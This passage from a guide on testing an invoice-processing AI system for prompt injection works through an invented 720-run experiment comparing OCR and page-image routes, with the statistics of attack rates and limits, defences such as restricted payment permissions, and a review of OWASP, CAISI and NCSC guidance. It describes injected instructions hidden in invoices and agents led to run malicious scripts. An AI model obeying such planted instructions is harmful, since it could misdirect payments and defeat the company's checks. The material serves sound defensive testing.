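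Because the instruction also failed as text, he couldn't tell whether the picture had offered any protection. The model could also have read the code near the top of the poster and missed the faint instruction further down. A reading check should therefore cover the injected passage itself. If the system uses OCR, the tester can look for the passage in the saved transcript. If the model receives page images, the tester can ask it to transcribe the passage in a separate session.

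Five failures on one poster are also very little evidence about other pictures, so a tester with limited time should add documents before adding runs. A fixed number of repeated runs, chosen in advance, is the easiest plan to explain. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a published tool that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* reports that the tool removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials in a typical evaluation with 200 items and ten runs of each. That could save a lot of money, but a tester shouldn't imitate it informally, because someone who stops as soon as the results look good will tend to report attack success rates that are too low.

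### Sixty invoices and 720 runs

Suppose the company draws 60 invoices and tests a clean and an injected version of each. It sends every version through two routes, OCR transcript and page image, and runs each three times:

60 invoices × 2 versions × 2 routes × 3 runs = 720 runs.

It uses six published instructions, each on ten randomly chosen invoices. Each instruction asks for a marker in place of the invoice details, and every invoice has a different marker. An invoice counts as failed if any of its three runs contains a wrong or missing detail. The results are invented:

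| Invoices with at least one failure, out of 60 | OCR transcript | Page image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean version: wrong or missing detail | 1 | 4 |
| Injected version: wrong or missing detail | 7 | 4 |
| Injected version: marker appears | 6 | 0 |

On the OCR route, the system failed on 1 clean and 7 injected invoices. To interpret these numbers, the tester has to check which invoices they were. Here, the invoice that failed when clean also failed when injected, with the same misread total. The other six failed only when injected. If the injection had no effect, each of those six would have been as likely to fail only in its clean version. The chance of all six pointing the same way, in either direction, would be

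2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 3%.

So chance is an unlikely explanation. If the clean failure had been on an eighth invoice, the count would be seven against one, and the chance of a split at least that uneven would be 7%. The evidence would be weaker, even though the totals would still be 1 and 7.

This calculation is unnecessary for the six invoices with markers, because the system could only have got the markers from the injected text. The injection therefore worked on 6 of 60 invoices, or 10%. With a sample of this size, the true rate for similar invoices and the same instructions could plausibly be from 4% to 21%.

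Suppose the marker appeared in all three runs for two of the invoices, in two runs for two others and in one run for the last two. The marker then appeared in 12 of the 180 injected OCR runs, or 6.7%. The report should include both this rate per attempt and the 10% of invoices for which the marker appeared at least once in three attempts, and label each.

The average can also hide one very effective instruction. If five of the six successes came from the same instruction, it worked on half of its ten invoices, and an attacker who knew this would use only that instruction. CAISI found a similar problem with averages over different goals. In its tests on an agent, the attacker achieved some goals far more often than the 57% average, including downloading and running a malicious script. A much more elaborate data theft succeeded less often but would have done great harm, so it still mattered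 despite its low rate.

The marker never appeared on the page-image route. By the rule of three, a result of 0 in 60 invoices is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Dividing by the 180 runs instead would give a limit of 1.7%, but would wrongly count three runs on one invoice as three separate invoices.

The reading check affects this limit too. If the model could transcribe the instruction on 54 of the 60 page images, the limit for instructions it can read is still about 5%. If it could transcribe only 12, the limit would be 22%, and the lack of successful injections would mostly reflect the model's failure to read the instruction.

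By the same rule, lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 invoices with no successful attack. Repeating the whole design with 300 invoices would take 3,600 runs, but finding the limit for one route takes only 300, one for each injected invoice. With its original 720 runs, the company could have tested 180 invoices once in each version on each route, which would have given a limit of 1.7%. But it would have learned less about attacks that work only occasionally.

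### Deciding what to change

The page-image route stopped every injection, but it also got details wrong on four clean invoices, compared with one for OCR. Suppose those errors occur in every run, and the company processes 10,000 invoices a year, of which 10 contain an instruction like those in the test. With OCR, it could expect less than one successful injection a year. Switching to page images would prevent that but, at the measured rates, add about 500 invoices with wrong details a year.

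The choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does, since a payment to a thief is worse than a misread due date. The difference between four errors and one could be chance. If the invoice that failed with OCR is among the four, only three invoices differ between the routes. A split that one-sided would happen by chance a quarter of the time, as often as three coin tosses all land the same way. The company should test more clean invoices before switching, which takes little effort and requires no attack.

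The number of doctored invoices is the least reliable figure in this calculation, and public records won't help much in estimating it. Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI, reports that prompt injection ranks first in OWASP's 2026 list of risks but would fall out of the top ten if only recorded incidents counted. The OWASP project's leaders think companies' efforts against prompt injection keep many attacks out of the records.

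Limits on what the system may do depend less on such guesses. In his article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C passes on the rule that a model's privileges should drop to the level of the party whose material it is processing. A supplier can't approve its own payment, so the system shouldn't be able to approve one while it reads the supplier's invoice.

The company has several options, and each needs a test of both security and utility:

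| Change | Test of security | Test of utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict permissions | Send forbidden requests straight to the payment software, without the model | Check that legitimate payments still go through, including to new suppliers |
| Require confirmation | Mix reports with false details into a clerk's normal work and count how many the clerk approves | Measure the extra time and the correct reports that the clerk rejects |
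| Change the route | Repeat the injected runs on the new route | Compare errors on clean invoices, as well as cost and speed |
| Add a filter | Use invoices and instructions that nobody used to tune the filter | Count false alarms, especially on harmless invoices with notes that look like instructions |
| Accept the risk | Check that staff would notice and could reverse the worst outcome | Nothing changes |

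OWASP recommends testing permissions directly because a rule that exists only in the system prompt works only if the model obeys it. The payment software should refuse every forbidden request. A model may make an occasional mistake, but if the software accepts even one such request, it has a fault or someone has set it up wrongly.

Confirmation is harder to test because clerks who know about the test will probably be more careful than usual. The trial should run long enough for approving reports to become routine. OWASP lists approval fatigue among the weaknesses testers should look for.

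Filters can look better in a test than they are. David C warns against blocking known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. A filter tuned on the 60 test invoices may block only those six instructions. A small sample can also make chance look like improvement. If a filter reduced the successful attacks from 6 invoices to 2 of the same 6, only four results would have changed, and there is a 12.5% chance that all four would change in the same direction by luck.

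Accepting the risk is reasonable if the system only drafts a report that a clerk compares with the invoice, but it's a poor choice if one successful injection could empty an account. David C says that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

The clerk's company should probably start by restricting payments to accounts already on file and keeping the OCR route until it has tested more clean invoices. Because known suppliers could still inflate their totals, a clerk should confirm any payment that doesn't match an order. The company should also log the system's failed payment requests, because an attacker may need several tries and, as David C points out, the failures could give early warning.

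After any change, including a new model version, OCR program, image setting or tool, the tester should repeat the whole test, not only the cases that failed before. A new filter, for example, could stop all six injections but also reject every photograph. OWASP also recommends running the test regularly and reviewing the set of attacks each time.

### Where official guidance stops short on images

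Official guidance supports most of these steps but gives little detail on testing images. OWASP's *AI security testing* mentions PDF extraction and OCR, but its prompt injection procedure has no step for checking whether a model could read an instruction in a picture. The variations it suggests, such as synonyms, encodings and changed formatting, are mainly for text. A separate OWASP test covers evasion attacks, in which altered inputs make a model perform its task wrongly, and it considers camera resolution, lighting, scaling and rotation. Testers could vary the same conditions for photographed invoices.

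The newest edition of the risk list, OWASP (2026), appeared on 3 August 2026. According to Respan, its entry on prompt injection, LLM01:2026, lists images and audio among the ways an injection can reach a model. The entry is useful for deciding what to test, but the list does not provide a test method.

OWASP also has a *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, which its *Resources Library* describes as an eight-phase method. NeuralTrust (2026), which contributed to the manual, reports that it covers attacks hidden in images and calls for testers to report success rates, false alarms and success over several attempts. It also recommends turning successful attacks into tests that developers rerun automatically after each change.

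The US guidance, from CAISI at NIST, is strongest on adaptive attacks. CAISI helped develop attacks on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simulated office, and they also worked in three other simulated settings, including a bank. So an attacker may not need to know a company's exact setup, and a company shouldn't rely on keeping its system prompt secret for protection. These experiments used text, though, and CAISI gives no advice on page images or OCR.

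David C's article covers design and monitoring rather than testing. Its example of an injection, hidden text in a CV, is close to the invoice case, but the article doesn't discuss images.

AISI mainly contributes tools. Besides the stopping tool and the AgentDojo test set, it offers Transect, which helps testers follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the record. None of its blog titles refers to a guide to testing for instructions in images or documents.

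A company that followed all this advice could therefore still run a test in which the OCR program dropped every instruction, and report that the system had resisted them. To avoid this, it also has to check the route and what the model could read. If its suppliers' files vary in type size, resolution or document type, its test files have to vary in the same ways.

### A checklist for reporting the test

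A report that says only "passed" is easy to read but impossible to check. Rates are more useful, together with enough detail for another team to repeat the test and a clear list of what nobody tested. Both OWASP and Respan insist on that last point, because readers may take an untested route for a safe one. The report should include:

- **Permission and setting:** who authorised the test, when it ran, and how the copy differed from the live system.
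- **Configuration:** the exact model version or digest, system prompt, image settings, tools, permissions and filters.
- **Routes:** every route into the system, which ones the team tested, and a saved example of what the model received on each.
- **Forbidden outcomes:** the list as it stood before the first run, how the team detected each outcome, and how many responses a person read.
- **Documents:** where they came from, how the team chose them, how many there were of each type, what data the team replaced, and a fingerprint of each file.
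- **Instructions:** the name and version of the published set, any changes, and which document contained which instruction.
- **Baseline and order:** what the clean version contained, and how the team mixed clean and injected runs.
- **Reading check:** the share of injected passages that reached the model legibly on each route.
- **Runs and counting:** the number of runs per document, the rule for counting a document as failed, and the number of blocked or unfinished responses.
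- **Results:** clean and injected results for each document, broken down by route, document type and instruction, with an upper limit for every zero.
- **Utility:** errors on clean documents, false alarms, speed and cost.
- **Gaps:** the routes, document types and kinds of attack that the team didn't test.
- **Decision and retest:** what the company changed or accepted, who decided, the results after each change, and what will trigger the next test.
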